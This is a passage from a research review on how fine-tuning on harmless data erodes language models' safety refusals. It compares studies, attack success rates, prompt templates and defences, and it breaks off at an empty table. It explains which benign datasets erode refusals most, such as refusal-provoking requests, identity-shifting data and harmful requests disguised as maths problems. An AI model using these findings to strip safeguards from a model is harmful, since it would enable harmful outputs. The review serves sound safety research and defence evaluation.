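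In the published examples, high scores may also partly reflect how close a request is to what the model refuses, but three examples are too few to establish a pattern. One of the highest-scoring requests is for the model's views on parenting, and the target answer is written as if by a parent. Another is for ways to fool a parent into believing that a child is too ill for school, and a third is for quick ways to lose all one's money. An aligned model might hedge or decline in each case. The lowest-scoring examples include a factual question about a scientist, answered from a biography, and a true-or-false question about whether cats have wings.

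On harmful requests, models fine-tuned on high-scoring data differed from the aligned model mainly in the probabilities of the first few tokens of their answers. Models fine-tuned on low-scoring data hardly differed from it at all.

### Refusal as a fragile output mechanism

In September 2026, Guo and colleagues proposed that a model's middle layers represent a request as harmful and its last layers turn this representation into a refusal, a step they call routing. In their account, benign fine-tuning disrupts routing, so the model can answer a request that it still represents as harmful.

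To find where refusals are most sensitive, they took 100 harmful requests with refusals as the target answers and computed the gradient *g* of each refusal's log-probability. They combined these gradients in a matrix for each part of the model:

$$F=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}g_i g_i^{\top}$$

The largest eigenvalue λ of this matrix, called sharpness, measures sensitivity in the most sensitive direction. A small change of length α in that direction alters the model's refusals by about ½λα². If λ rises from 1 to 11.2, the same small change has 11.2 times the effect.

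Before the team's safety training, a single direction accounted for 49.1% of the measured sensitivity of refusals and 27.1% of that of answers to science questions. Safety training then reduced sharpness about a hundredfold in most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, sharpness rose 11.2-fold in one component of the last layer but kept falling in the middle layers. In a comparison model trained on science questions, the same fine-tuning raised the sharpness for correct answers only 1.2-fold.

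The rise could be a result of lost refusals as well as a cause, because less probable tokens have larger gradients. If the probability of the first refusal token falls from 0.99 to 0.1, the size of the gradient on its raw score grows from 0.01 to 0.9, and its square grows 8,100-fold. A model that has stopped refusing for any reason would therefore tend to have sharper refusals by this measure. This does not explain why the rise occurred only in the last layers.

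Guo and colleagues then swapped hidden states between the aligned model and the fine-tuned one. For each harmful request, they measured the margin by which the strongest refusal token outscored the strongest compliance token at the start of the answer. Inserting the aligned model's last-layer hidden state into the fine-tuned model closed 96.9% of the gap between the two models' margins. The reverse swap made the aligned model's margin negative, meaning that its strongest compliance token now outscored its strongest refusal token.

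That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the model computes its next token directly from the last layer's hidden state, so copying that state from the aligned model almost guarantees the aligned model's output. Swaps at earlier layers are more informative, and their smaller effects suggest that much of the change happens late in the network.

The ASR results do not depend on this interpretation. The team tested the models as released and after extra safety training, either on refusals or with direct preference optimisation (DPO). They then fine-tuned all the weights on Alpaca. The table shows the ASR on HEx-PHI, as judged by GPT-4o mini.

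| Model | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, as released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 256 added safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3.1, about 10,000 added safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% |
| Llama 3.1, aligned by DPO | 0% | 67.0% | 67.9% |
| Qwen2.5, as released | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5, about 10,000 added safety examples | 0% | 67.5% | 57.6% |

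The 75.4% for Llama 3.1, which the study sometimes labels Llama 3, is therefore not an isolated result. The first 100 examples caused most of the damage, and fifty times as much data made little further difference. A perfect score before fine-tuning gave almost no protection. Most of these figures are averages over two runs, so differences of a few points between rows mean little.

When the team fine-tuned the released Llama model with LoRA, its ASR was only 2.4% with the same 100 examples but 44.8% with 5,000. They attribute the low figure to LoRA limiting changes near the output, though it would fit equally well if damage depended on how far the weights move.

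Adding a refusal opening to the answer also restored much of the lost safety without further training. It lowered the ASR from 59.6% to 2.1% in the fine-tuned Llama model that had received 10,000 safety examples, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the one that had received 256. Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that the model's safety knowledge survived. But Qi, Panda and colleagues found that a refusal opening worked just as well on the base version of Llama 2, which had never had safety training, so the recovery may show only that any language model tends to continue an apology with a refusal. Recovery after training on ten safety examples is better evidence that safety knowledge survived, though the study would need to train a base model on the same ten to show that fine-tuned models relearn unusually fast.

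### Answering harmless requests that the model first refuses

If refusals fail because a model becomes more compliant, the most damaging harmless examples might be those that require the largest change in compliance. Wang, Hu and colleagues tested this idea in *Safety Offset Learning* (October 2026). Aligned models refuse some harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Training a model to answer such requests replaces refusals with answers, as does training on openly harmful data. The hypothesis is that a model that learns to stop refusing these harmless requests can also stop refusing harmful ones.

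Whether the drop in refusals carries over to other requests should depend on what the model learns. If every training request the model refused at first had the same unusual heading, it could learn to ignore the heading and remain just as likely to refuse everything else. Wang, Hu and colleagues call this a shortcut, and predict that safety erodes only if the model refuses many of the training requests at first and no shortcut is available.

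They tested this in a controlled comparison, using two sets of harmless examples with the same target answers to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model initially refused 94% of the requests in one set and 91% in the other. Its attack success rate (ASR) on AdvBench was 5% after 300 updates on the set with a shortcut and 69% after the same training on the set without one. Both ASRs were measured by keyword matching, so they may overstate how often the model gave harmful help.

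These two sets are part of an experiment with nine. Across all nine, the initial refusal rate was almost uncorrelated with the later ASR (Spearman correlation 0.10). In the six sets with a shortcut, the ASR never exceeded 0.17, even when the model had first refused every request. In the three sets without a shortcut, the ASR rose from 0.11 to 0.32 to 0.69 as initial refusals rose from 0.33 to 0.43 to 0.91. The team trained only one model on each set. A gap of 64 points is unlikely to come from the random seed alone, but smaller differences could.

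A second experiment varied initial refusals but kept the target answers the same. The researchers made four matched sets of 100 examples and fine-tuned the same Llama model on each for 250 updates. Gemini 3 Flash rated the answers to AdvBench prompts from 1 to 5.

| Matched set | Requests refused before fine-tuning | Harmfulness score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6% | 1.07 |
| Second | 18% | 1.62 |
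| Third | 49% | 1.72 |
| Fourth | 88% | 2.03 |

Training on the same answers with their original requests gave a score of 1.00, so the answers alone were not responsible. The order of the sets supports the hypothesis, but the score rose unevenly. More than half of the rise came as refusals increased from 6% to 18%, while the much larger increase from 18% to 49% added only 0.10. Each set again had only one run, and repeating the runs could change the order of the two middle sets.

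The requests also differed in ways other than how often the model refused them. Some may have fitted their answers less well, which could disturb a model for a different reason. In a smaller Llama model, a control with generic rewording gave a harmfulness score of 1.27, compared with 1.04 for ordinary Alpaca and 2.47 for the set designed to provoke refusals. Generic rewording alone therefore explains only a small part of the effect.

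To isolate the effect of the direction of training, Wang, Hu and colleagues also fine-tuned models on refusals to the same requests. Under their hypothesis, safety should survive this training, and the ASR did fall to zero. But one of the resulting models refused every harmless request in a separate test and another refused 66.5% of them, so their zero ASR is little evidence that safety survived. The team reports the control as unresolved. The model trained on ordinary answers refused only 3.5% of harmless requests, compared with 3.0% before fine-tuning.

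### How ordinary datasets compare

The researchers also compared their own dataset with familiar ones by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each with LoRA for 300 updates. The table gives the initial refusal rate and the harmfulness scores on three sets of requests. The refusal rate for ordinary Alpaca comes from a separate sample of 200 requests.

| Fine-tuning data | Refused at first | AdvBench | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench |
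|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Alpaca | 3.0% | 1.13 | 1.69 | 1.36 |
| Gradient-selected Alpaca | 2.0% | 1.59 | 2.24 | 1.88 |
| Identity-shifting data | 8.0% | 1.00 | 1.68 | 1.38 |
| Harmless requests chosen to provoke refusals | 34.2% | 2.82 | 2.78 | 2.74 |
| Openly harmful data | 98.0% | 4.64 | 3.46 | 3.80 |

On AdvBench, ordinary Alpaca and the identity data left the model almost as safe as before, although both had seriously damaged safety in other experiments. The gradient-selected examples did more damage than ordinary Alpaca on all three tests, but far less than openly harmful data. He and colleagues had found the selected examples about as damaging as openly harmful data with Llama 2. The selected examples may suit Llama 2 better than Llama 3.1, and LoRA may also have weakened their effect.

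The dataset designed to provoke refusals damaged safety more than any other benign dataset in all three models tested, even though Llama Guard flagged none of its contents. Qwen3-4B's harmfulness score on AdvBench was 2.08 after fine-tuning on this dataset, compared with 1.00 after fine-tuning on ordinary Alpaca. The keyword ASR makes the damage look worse than the judge's ratings do. In Llama 3.1, 94% of answers contained no refusal phrase, but the judge's average rating of 2.82 means that many of them gave limited help or none.

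Ordinary datasets probably contain too few initially refused requests for this effect to explain most of the erosion they cause. The team mixed their examples with ordinary Alpaca data in datasets of 1,000 and trained a smaller Llama model on each. The keyword ASR was 11% when their examples made up a tenth of the dataset and 15% when they made up half, and it reached 94% only when they made up all of it. Llama 3.1 refused just 3% of ordinary Alpaca requests, so the 75.4% that Guo and colleagues measured after full fine-tuning must have come mostly from something else.

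### Compliance and closeness to harmful data

The compliance direction and the two-sided gradient score both come from compliant answers and refusals to the same harmful requests, but the first uses hidden states and the second uses gradients. Both estimate how strongly an example pushes a model from refusing towards answering. This would explain why gradient matching worked poorly with harmful anchors alone.

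The drift score of Wang, Zhang and colleagues makes the connection more explicit. Let θ be the aligned model's weights, θ′ the weights after one step on a harmless example *z*, and θ_danger the weights of a copy trained on harmful answers. A first-order approximation gives

$$\eta\big[\ell(z;\theta)-\ell(z;\theta_{\text{danger}})\big]\approx(\theta'-\theta)\cdot(\theta_{\text{danger}}-\theta)$$

The right-hand side measures how far the step moves the model towards the harmful copy. The left-hand side compares how well the two models predict the harmless answer. If the loss on that answer is 40 in the aligned model and 35 in the harmful copy, the harmful copy assigns it e⁵, or about 150, times the probability. The harmful copy has learned to answer directly and without reservations, so it may favour answers written that way on any subject. The approximation is rough because it assumes that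 the two models are close together, but thousands of training examples separate them.

Guo and colleagues nevertheless present their account as an alternative to gradient-based explanations. They fine-tuned the released Llama 3.1 on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful data, and the attack success rate was still 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for random examples. They conclude that gradients affect how severe the damage is, but that safety can collapse without a close match. This is good evidence against the idea that a few unusual examples cause all the erosion. But their ranking used only harmful anchors, not safe ones, and He and colleagues had already found that this version fails on Alpaca. The experiment therefore rules out closeness to harmful anchors alone as the main cause, but it doesn't test the version that also uses safe anchors.

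Similarity to harmful data alone also failed to pick out the damaging dataset in *Safety Offset Learning*. Wang, Hu and colleagues trained on two harmless datasets with the same answers, one using requests that provoked refusals and the other using the original requests. After 25 updates, they compared the changes in one group of attention weights with those caused by an openly harmful dataset. The cosine similarity was 0.14 for the requests that provoked refusals and 0.11 for the original requests. For a second harmful dataset, the figures were 0.30 and 0.29. The gaps were wider among the 5% of weights where the two harmless runs differed most (0.13 against 0.04, and 0.23 against 0.20), so the damaging component may be a small part of the total update. The team did not compare the changes with those from training on refusals, the comparison that made gradient matching work.

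The gradient-selected Alpaca set is the hardest to explain if safety erodes because the model is trained to answer requests it first refused. The model refused only 2% of the requests in this set, a smaller share than in ordinary Alpaca, yet training on them eroded safety more. However, a request can make refusal more probable even when the model answers it. Of the harmless requests that Wang, Hu and colleagues designed to provoke refusals, 658 failed to do so, but 99.7% of these still made refusal more probable than the original request did. Nobody has reported the same measurement for gradient-selected examples. If refusal is no more probable for them than for random Alpaca requests, something else must cause their effect, and the most likely candidate is the uniform openings of lists and sums.

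## Why the same dataset looks mild in one study and damaging in another

Wang, Hu and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary Alpaca left Llama 3.1 almost as safe as before, but Guo and colleagues got the same model to answer three quarters of harmful requests by training it on 100 Alpaca examples. Both results can be right, because measured erosion depends on the model, the training recipe and the test as well as the data. The table compares four kinds of data across studies. "Selected Alpaca" means the examples that two-sided gradient matching ranks highest.

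| Data | Study | Model | Amount | Weights trained | Test | Judge | ASR | Harmfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Qi and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | about 50,000 | All | HEx-PHI | GPT-4 | 16.1% | – |
| Alpaca | He and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 100 | All | AdvBench | GPT-3.5 | 13.0% | 1.6 |
| Alpaca | Guan and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 100 | All | HEx-PHI | GPT-4 | – | 1.13 |
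| Alpaca | He and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 100 | All | AdvBench | GPT-3.5 | 25.9% | – |
| Alpaca | *DataShield* | Llama 3 8B | 1,000 | LoRA | DirectHarm4 | Llama Guard 3 | 36.75% | – |
| Alpaca | Guo and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | All | HEx-PHI | GPT-4o mini | 75.4% | – |
| Alpaca | Guo and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | LoRA | HEx-PHI | GPT-4o mini | 2.4% | – |
| Alpaca | Wang, Hu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 300 updates | LoRA | AdvBench | Judge model | – | 1.13 |
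| Selected Alpaca | He and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 100 | All | AdvBench | GPT-3.5 | 66.5% | 3.8 |
| Selected Alpaca | Guan and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 100 | All | HEx-PHI | GPT-4 | – | 3.52 |
| Selected Alpaca | He and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 100 | All | AdvBench | GPT-3.5 | 43.3% | – |
| Selected Alpaca | Li and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 1,000 | LoRA | DirectHarm4 | Llama Guard 3 | 11.0% | – |
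| Selected Alpaca | Wang, Hu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 300 updates | LoRA | AdvBench | Judge model | – | 1.59 |
| GSM8K | He and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 100 | All | AdvBench | GPT-3.5 | 41.0% | 2.7 |
| GSM8K | Qi, Panda and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Full set | All | HEx-PHI | GPT-4 | 3.3% | – |
| GSM8K | Eiras and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Full set | LoRA | AdvBench | HarmBench classifier | 0% | – |
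| Identity-shifting | Qi and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 10 | All | HEx-PHI | GPT-4 | 72.1% | – |
| Identity-shifting | Qi and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 10 | LoRA | HEx-PHI | GPT-4 | 67.3% | – |
| Identity-shifting | Wang, Hu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 300 updates | LoRA | AdvBench | Judge model | – | 1.00 |

The last two columns are different scales, and no formula converts one into the other. Each does set limits on the other, though. If a judge gives a share *A* of the answers a 5, the rest get between 1 and 4, so the average rating *S* must satisfy

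$$1+4A \;\le\; S \;\le\; 4+A$$

An ASR of 72.1% therefore implies a score of at least 3.88, while a score of 1.00 means no answer was rated 5, so the two identity-shifting results conflict. Scores in the middle of the scale are too imprecise for this comparison, because a score of 3 is consistent with any ASR from 0% to 50%.

### One hundred Alpaca examples: 25.9% and 75.4%

Guo et al. and He et al. both trained all the weights on 100 examples for 25 steps, so LoRA, the number of examples and the number of steps can't explain the gap between their results.

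Scoring probably explains only a little of the difference between the studies. GPT-4o mini sorted answers into safe and unsafe, while He and colleagues counted only answers rated 5, so their method could have missed milder harm. But their Llama 2 model had an average score of 1.6 with 13.0% of answers rated 5, so at most about 6% could have been rated 3 or 4. Keyword matching, an even looser measure, gave 18.7%. The Llama 3 model could have given more partly harmful answers, but hardly enough to explain a gap of 50 points.

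The choice of test requests doesn't seem to explain why the 75.4% result is so high, because the test used there, HEx-PHI, appears to give lower scores than AdvBench. Guan and colleagues followed the same recipe on Llama 2 but used HEx-PHI with GPT-4 as the judge. They got 1.13 instead of 1.6 for random examples and 1.38 instead of 2.5 for all of Alpaca. The scores for the selected examples were close (3.52 and 3.8), so the choice of test and judge mattered most where the damage was mild.

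The change from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 does not seem to explain the difference either. *DataShield* compared the two models after LoRA fine-tuning on random Alpaca examples and found a lower ASR in Llama 3.1 (26.25%) than in Llama 3 (36.75%).

Nobody has tested the remaining explanations on this pair of results. The learning rate is a good candidate, since the model Guo and colleagues trained lost 13.6 points on MMLU in only 25 updates, which suggests large steps. The prompt template is another candidate.

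The text of Alpaca may also differ between studies, because researchers use both the original and later versions with corrected or rewritten answers. Answers average at most 65 tokens in Pandey and colleagues' Alpaca data but 138 in Li and colleagues', so the two teams probably trained on different texts. The version does affect the quality of the fine-tuned model's answers. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 2 on the original and on a version with answers by GPT-4, then measured how often a judge preferred the model's answers to a reference model's. This win rate fell from 82.92% to 26.32% with the original and to 73.98% with the GPT-4 answers. They did not compare the two versions for safety.

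The contrast between 75.4% and 2.4% has a clearer cause, because Guo and colleagues changed only the training method. The lower figure, from LoRA, also removes much of their apparent conflict with Wang, Hu and colleagues, who used LoRA too. The latter's score of 1.13 implies that at most about 3% of answers were rated 5. However, LoRA gave much less protection with 5,000 examples, and in the 2023 experiments Alpaca did more damage with LoRA than with full training.

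### Identity-shifting data: 72.1% and a score of 1.00

LoRA cannot explain this contrast, since Qi and colleagues still measured 67.3% when they used it. Too little training probably doesn't explain it either, because Wang, Hu and colleagues made 300 updates and the 2023 team made five.

The test prompt is a more likely explanation for the difference. Qi and colleagues kept the obedient persona in their test prompt, and the AI agent's audit suggested that nearly all the erosion from such data appears only with that persona. If Wang, Hu and colleagues tested their model with an ordinary prompt, that alone could produce a score near 1.

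The data may not be the same either. Llama 3.1 at first refused 8.0% of the identity-shifting requests. Ten conversations with one answer each can only give multiples of 10%, so the set was probably larger and similar to the original only in style. Llama 3.1 may also resist this persona better than Llama 2 did. Training Llama 3.1 on the original ten conversations and testing it with and without the persona would separate these possibilities.

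### How the prompt template changes the result

Lyu and colleagues studied the effect of the prompt template, the fixed text around a user's message, by fine-tuning Llama-2-7b-Chat on GSM8K with one template and testing it with another. Their bare template added little beyond the markers of a user's turn. The Alpaca template also had text introducing the message as an instruction that needs a suitable response, and the safety template included Meta's recommended system prompt, an instruction to be helpful but avoid harmful content. They trained for six passes over the data at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, with three seeds. The table shows the ASR on DirectHarm4, as judged by GPT-4.

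| Template in training | Tested with bare | Tested with Alpaca | Tested with safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.75% | 4.75% | 0.00% |
| Bare | 11.00% | 20.50% | 1.08% |
| Alpaca | 8.08% | 46.42% | 1.00% |
| Safety | 6.83% | 18.92% | 18.08% |

The models in the third row answered either 46% or 1% of the harmful requests, depending only on the text around the request. Models trained with a version of the Alpaca template that omits the chat markers varied even more, answering 57.50% with the training template and 0.08% with the safety template. These gaps are as large as most of the gaps between studies, even though the model, maths problems, judge and harmful requests stayed the same.

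Lyu and colleagues suggest that a model which has learned to comply in one format complies most readily in that format. This fits the models trained with the Alpaca template, but using different templates for training and testing is not enough to keep a model safe. Models trained with the bare template were less safe when tested with the Alpaca one. The pattern is clearest in the last column, where the safety prompt kept the ASR near 1% if it had not appeared in fine-tuning and failed if it had.

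The team therefore recommends fine-tuning without a safety prompt and adding one afterwards. When the researchers trained with the bare template, this gave slightly lower maths accuracy (30.00%) than using the safety template in both stages (33.51%). When they trained with the Alpaca template, switching to the safety template afterwards reduced accuracy from 33.08% to 21.76%.

Whether GSM8K appeared to erode GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety depended on the template. With the bare template in both training and testing, the attack success rate (ASR) on DirectHarm4 fell from 27.25% to 22.75% after fine-tuning. With the safety template in both, it rose from 0.75% to 27.00%. Mistral 7B's ASR rose in both cases, from 50.00% to 77.25% with the bare template and from 4.50% to 48.00% with the safety template. The recommended combination, training with the bare template and testing with the safety template,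 reduced Mistral's erosion but didn't prevent it, since the ASR was 19.00%, compared with 4.50% before fine-tuning.

Lyu and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 separately on 600,000 examples from OpenOrca, a general collection with explained answers, and on ChatDoctor, about 100,000 conversations between patients and doctors. With the bare template throughout, the ASR on DirectHarm4 rose from 2.75% to 36.25% after OpenOrca but fell from 4.50% to 3.05% after ChatDoctor. When the OpenOrca model was tested with the safety template, its rate was 2.50%. The OpenOrca figures come from a single run and the two training recipes differed, so these results don't cleanly rank the datasets. On AdvBench the OpenOrca model's rate was only 2.12%. Kim and colleagues found almost no erosion from ORCA, a similar dataset, but they relied on AdvBench, and a harder test might have changed that result.

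The wording of a harmful request can also resemble the training data. To test this, the researchers assembled 100 requests that open like school maths problems and turn harmful at the end. With the bare template, Llama 2 answered 4% of them before training on GSM8K and 22% afterwards. Adding 2,483 safety examples to the training data cut the ASR on DirectHarm4 from 11.00% to 0.25%, but the model still answered 14% of the requests disguised as maths problems. A test made only of direct commands would have missed most of the remaining erosion.

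In the cross-study table, the 16.1% that Qi and colleagues reported for Alpaca may be higher than another template would have given, because they used the Alpaca template for both training and testing, which was the most damaging chat combination for GSM8K. Templates do not explain the 41.0% that He and colleagues measured on AdvBench after training on 100 maths problems, since none of the 25 template combinations that Lyu and colleagues tried gave more than 10.83% on that test.

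### Variation between repeated runs

Results vary even when the training recipe is identical. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Dolly and on an Alpaca sample of the same size (14,624 examples). They used LoRA, repeated each run with five random seeds and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. They then used a judge model to count how many of the 440 requests in SORRY-Bench each saved version fulfilled.

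In the most extreme case, Llama fine-tuned for four passes over Dolly fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 requests. The researchers also tested individual models five times each at a temperature of 0.7, which adds some randomness to word choice. The results usually varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals, so fine-tuning made the models harder to measure consistently as well as less safe. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 slightly increased Llama's average rate and made no clear difference for Mistral.

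The absolute rates may not carry over to well-aligned models. Fraser and colleagues describe both models as instruction-tuned, but they link to repositories that contain the base versions.

The researchers also tested whether the mechanics of fine-tuning could cause the erosion by training Llama on its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions. This did far less damage than training on the original answers, so LoRA and reduced numerical precision alone do not explain the erosion. The researchers attribute the difference to new content or format in the original answers. But a model already assigns high probability to its own answers, so training on them produces small gradients, and the smaller damage could equally be due to the weights changing less.

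Results from OpenAI's fine-tuning service are harder to interpret because they may reflect OpenAI's safeguards as well as the dataset. After training on either dataset, GPT-4o mini fulfilled fewer harmful requests than before. The service's log listed a check against usage policies, and Fraser and colleagues suspect that OpenAI adds safety measures of its own.

### What must be equal before two datasets can be ranked

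When answer lengths differ between two datasets, a comparison cannot match the number of examples, answer tokens, updates and batch size all at once. Suppose answers average 50 tokens in one dataset and 200 in the other. Training on 100 examples from each, for five passes in batches of 20, gives both models 25 updates, but one model trains on four times as many answer tokens. Using 400 of the shorter examples equalises the tokens but raises that model's updates to 100. Increasing its batch size to 80 brings the updates back to 25, but then the batch sizes and numbers of examples differ. Researchers should therefore report which quantities they held fixed, and ideally repeat the comparison with different ones fixed.

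Even careful studies can compare datasets that contain different amounts of text. Fraser and colleagues matched Alpaca and Dolly by number of examples, but OpenAI charged $37.95 for a run on Dolly and $17.42 for one on Alpaca, which implies that Dolly contained about twice as many tokens.

In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four datasets with equal token budgets and measured its average attack success rate (ASR) under five jailbreak prompts, using a classifier as the judge. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning gave an ASR of 8.5% for GSM8K and 11.9% to 12.4% for engineering, legal and cybersecurity data, with margins of error below 2 points. GSM8K looks slightly milder, and the other three are indistinguishable. When the researchers added a penalty for departing from the original model, all four datasets gave 11.0% to 12.0%, and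 the order disappeared. Comparisons between datasets therefore also need to use the same training objective, and a ranking under one objective may not hold under another.

The learning rate may also affect which dataset looks more damaging. Kim and colleagues found that identity-shifting data damaged Llama 2's safety much more than Alpaca did under default settings, but the order reversed when each dataset had its best settings. A shared learning rate is formally fair but could happen to favour either dataset. Testing several rates would show whether the order depends on that choice. Templates need the same check, with every dataset run on the same set of training and test templates, including a test template that did not appear in training.

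The number of runs determines how small a difference a study can detect. If the ASR has a standard deviation of σ between runs and each dataset gets *n* runs, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

$$\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$$

If the standard deviation across runs (σ) is 10 points, as is typical in the 100-example experiments by He and colleagues, the standard error of the difference between two datasets is 14 points with one run each and 6 points with five runs each. Detecting a true gap of 10 points at two standard errors would take eight runs per dataset. Most results in the cross-study table come from far fewer runs.

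Each run should also use a fresh random sample, because changing only the seed doesn't show how much results vary between samples. In the random baselines for Llama 3, Li and colleagues found an attack success rate 30 points higher for Dolly than for Alpaca, but *DataShield*, using the same test and judge, found the two datasets level.

### Matching task performance instead

Comparing datasets at equal numbers of updates and tokens is artificial for someone who wants to deploy a model. People fine-tune a model to improve it at a task, then keep the version that performs best. Alpaca is therefore a strange test for Llama 2. Fine-tuning on it greatly reduced the model's win rate, so Lyu and colleagues chose other datasets.

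Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) make the general case for choosing settings by task performance in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They fine-tuned four models with LoRA on tasks with checkable answers, including GSM8K, ARC (school science questions) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions). For each model and task, they picked the most accurate version and used Llama Guard 3 to judge that version's answers to 1,840 harmful questions from four sources. The table shows how fine-tuning changed the results for two of the models.

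| Task | Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B: harmful answers | Qwen3 4B: accuracy | Qwen3 4B: harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 45.9% → 68.5% | 5.1% → 6.9% | 57.7% → 72.8% | 27.0% → 8.5% |
| Science questions with reasoning | 48.1% → 74.1% | 5.1% → 3.6% | 29.5% → 75.3% | 27.0% → 14.2% |
| ARC | 76.4% → 85.6% | 5.1% → 6.5% | 78.2% → 86.9% | 27.0% → 48.7% |
| BoolQ | 72.0% → 90.8% | 5.1% → 7.8% | 87.2% → 90.1% | 27.0% → 5.2% |

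None of the tasks changed Llama's rate by more than 3 points, but *RefusalGuard* reports ASRs above 30% for the same model after GSM8K. Part of that gap must come from the scoring, because *RefusalGuard* counts every answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack. A similar measure also gave higher rates than Llama Guard when Vishnubhotla and colleagues applied it to models trained on Alpaca.

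The highest figure in the table is probably a measurement error. After training on ARC, Qwen answered many harmful questions with a single letter, and Llama Guard labelled many of those letters unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend checking whether answers are coherent before trusting a safety score. Their finding also makes it less likely that Llama Guard was too lenient when Wang, Zhang and colleagues found little erosion from training on Dolly's shortest answers.

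Even with selection by accuracy, the measured change in safety still depended on which safety test was used. The Llama model trained on GSM8K scored as safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on questions from BeaverTails.

It also tends to select late versions of a model, and the evidence conflicts on whether these are safer. In this study, harmful answers generally increased during the first two passes over the data and then declined. Fraser and colleagues found that harmful answers kept increasing or stayed level with further passes over Alpaca and Dolly. Lyu and colleagues saw a general increase on GSM8K, except when they added the safety prompt only at test time.

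Accuracy is not directly comparable across tasks. Scores of 68% on GSM8K and 91% on BoolQ do not mean that a model has learned equal amounts from each, and general instruction data has no single correct measure of success. Matching models by accuracy works best within one task. He and colleagues, for example, found very different attack success rates among sets of maths problems that gave nearly equal accuracy. For datasets with different purposes, comparing the best version of each model shows what a customer would probably deploy, while comparing models trained on equal tokens and updates is better for finding out which property of the data causes the damage. Researchers could report both comparisons from the same runs by saving the model at regular intervals and testing every saved version for accuracy and safety.

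## What a defence tested on one dataset has shown

If a model fine-tuned with a defence answers 2% of harmful requests, the defence may have prevented a great deal of safety erosion or none, depending on what share an undefended model answers after fine-tuning on the same data. With benign data, that share has ranged from almost zero to about 90%.

### The share of erosion prevented

Three attack success rates (ASRs) are enough to show how much of the safety erosion a defence prevented: the aligned model's ASR before fine-tuning (original), its ASR after fine-tuning without the defence (undefended), and its ASR after fine-tuning with the defence (defended).

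$$\text{share prevented}=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{undefended}}-\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{defended}}}{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{undefended}}-\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{original}}}$$

The denominator is the safety erosion, and the numerator is the part of it that the defence removed. A share of 100% means the model is as safe as before fine-tuning, 0% means the defence made no difference, and a negative share means the defence increased the erosion. If a study omits the original ASR, setting it to zero gives a minimum for a positive share, since a higher value would shrink the denominator.

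Suppose a test has 330 requests and the original model refuses all of them. A team tries the same defence on a mild dataset and on a damaging one.

| Hypothetical dataset | Undefended | Defended | Harmful answers prevented | Share prevented | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 3% | 2% | about 3 | 33% | −50% to 100% |
| Damaging | 50% | 30% | 66 | 40% | 25% to 55% |

The standard error of the difference between two ASRs *p* and *q*, each measured on *n* requests, is

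$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)+q(1-q)}{n}}$$

On the mild dataset, the standard error of the improvement is 1.2 percentage points, which is larger than the 1-point improvement itself. The result is consistent with a defence that prevents all the erosion or one that adds to it. The test would need nearly 2,000 requests for a drop from 3% to 2% to equal two standard errors. On the damaging dataset, the improvement is 20 points with a standard error of 3.7, so the effect is clear. These standard errors treat the two sets of answers as independent and leave out variation between training runs, which would make them larger.

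The same defence leaves an ASR of 2% on the mild dataset and 30% on the damaging one. A paper with only the mild result could truthfully report the 2%, but readers might then expect a similar ASR with other data and would have no way to infer the 30% from that result.

### Baselines in published tests

Published defences are hard to compare because their developers rarely test them on the same data. *SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025) examined 24 defences and found that more than 60% were tested on a combination of datasets that no other defence used.

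Two recent defences work on the model's internal structure. *RefusalGuard* identifies directions in the hidden states that are involved in refusing and penalises changes along them during fine-tuning. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, propose GuardSpace, which starts by running harmful prompts through the aligned model and recording the inputs *X* that reach each layer. It then trains two small matrices *A* and *B*, as LoRA does, but places a fixed matrix *P* after them, chosen so that *PX* = 0. The layer's output on the recorded inputs is therefore

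$$(W'+BAP)X=W'X$$

whatever values *A* and *B* take. Here *W′* is the frozen part of the layer's weights. In principle this protection doesn't depend on the fine-tuning data at all, which is a good reason to hope that it carries over from one dataset to another. But the equation covers only the recorded inputs. A new harmful request benefits only as far as its hidden states resemble theirs, so the test requests should come from a different collection.

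The table compares these two with five earlier defences. Qi, Panda and colleagues penalised departures from the aligned model's probabilities, most strongly in the opening tokens. Lyu and colleagues added a safety prompt only at test time, and Kim and colleagues searched for better training settings. Li and colleagues and *DataShield* each removed the 20% of the data that scored highest on their own measure of danger. A dash marks a figure missing from the comparison.

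| Study | Model | Fine-tuning data | Harmful examples | Original ASR | Undefended ASR | Defended ASR | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
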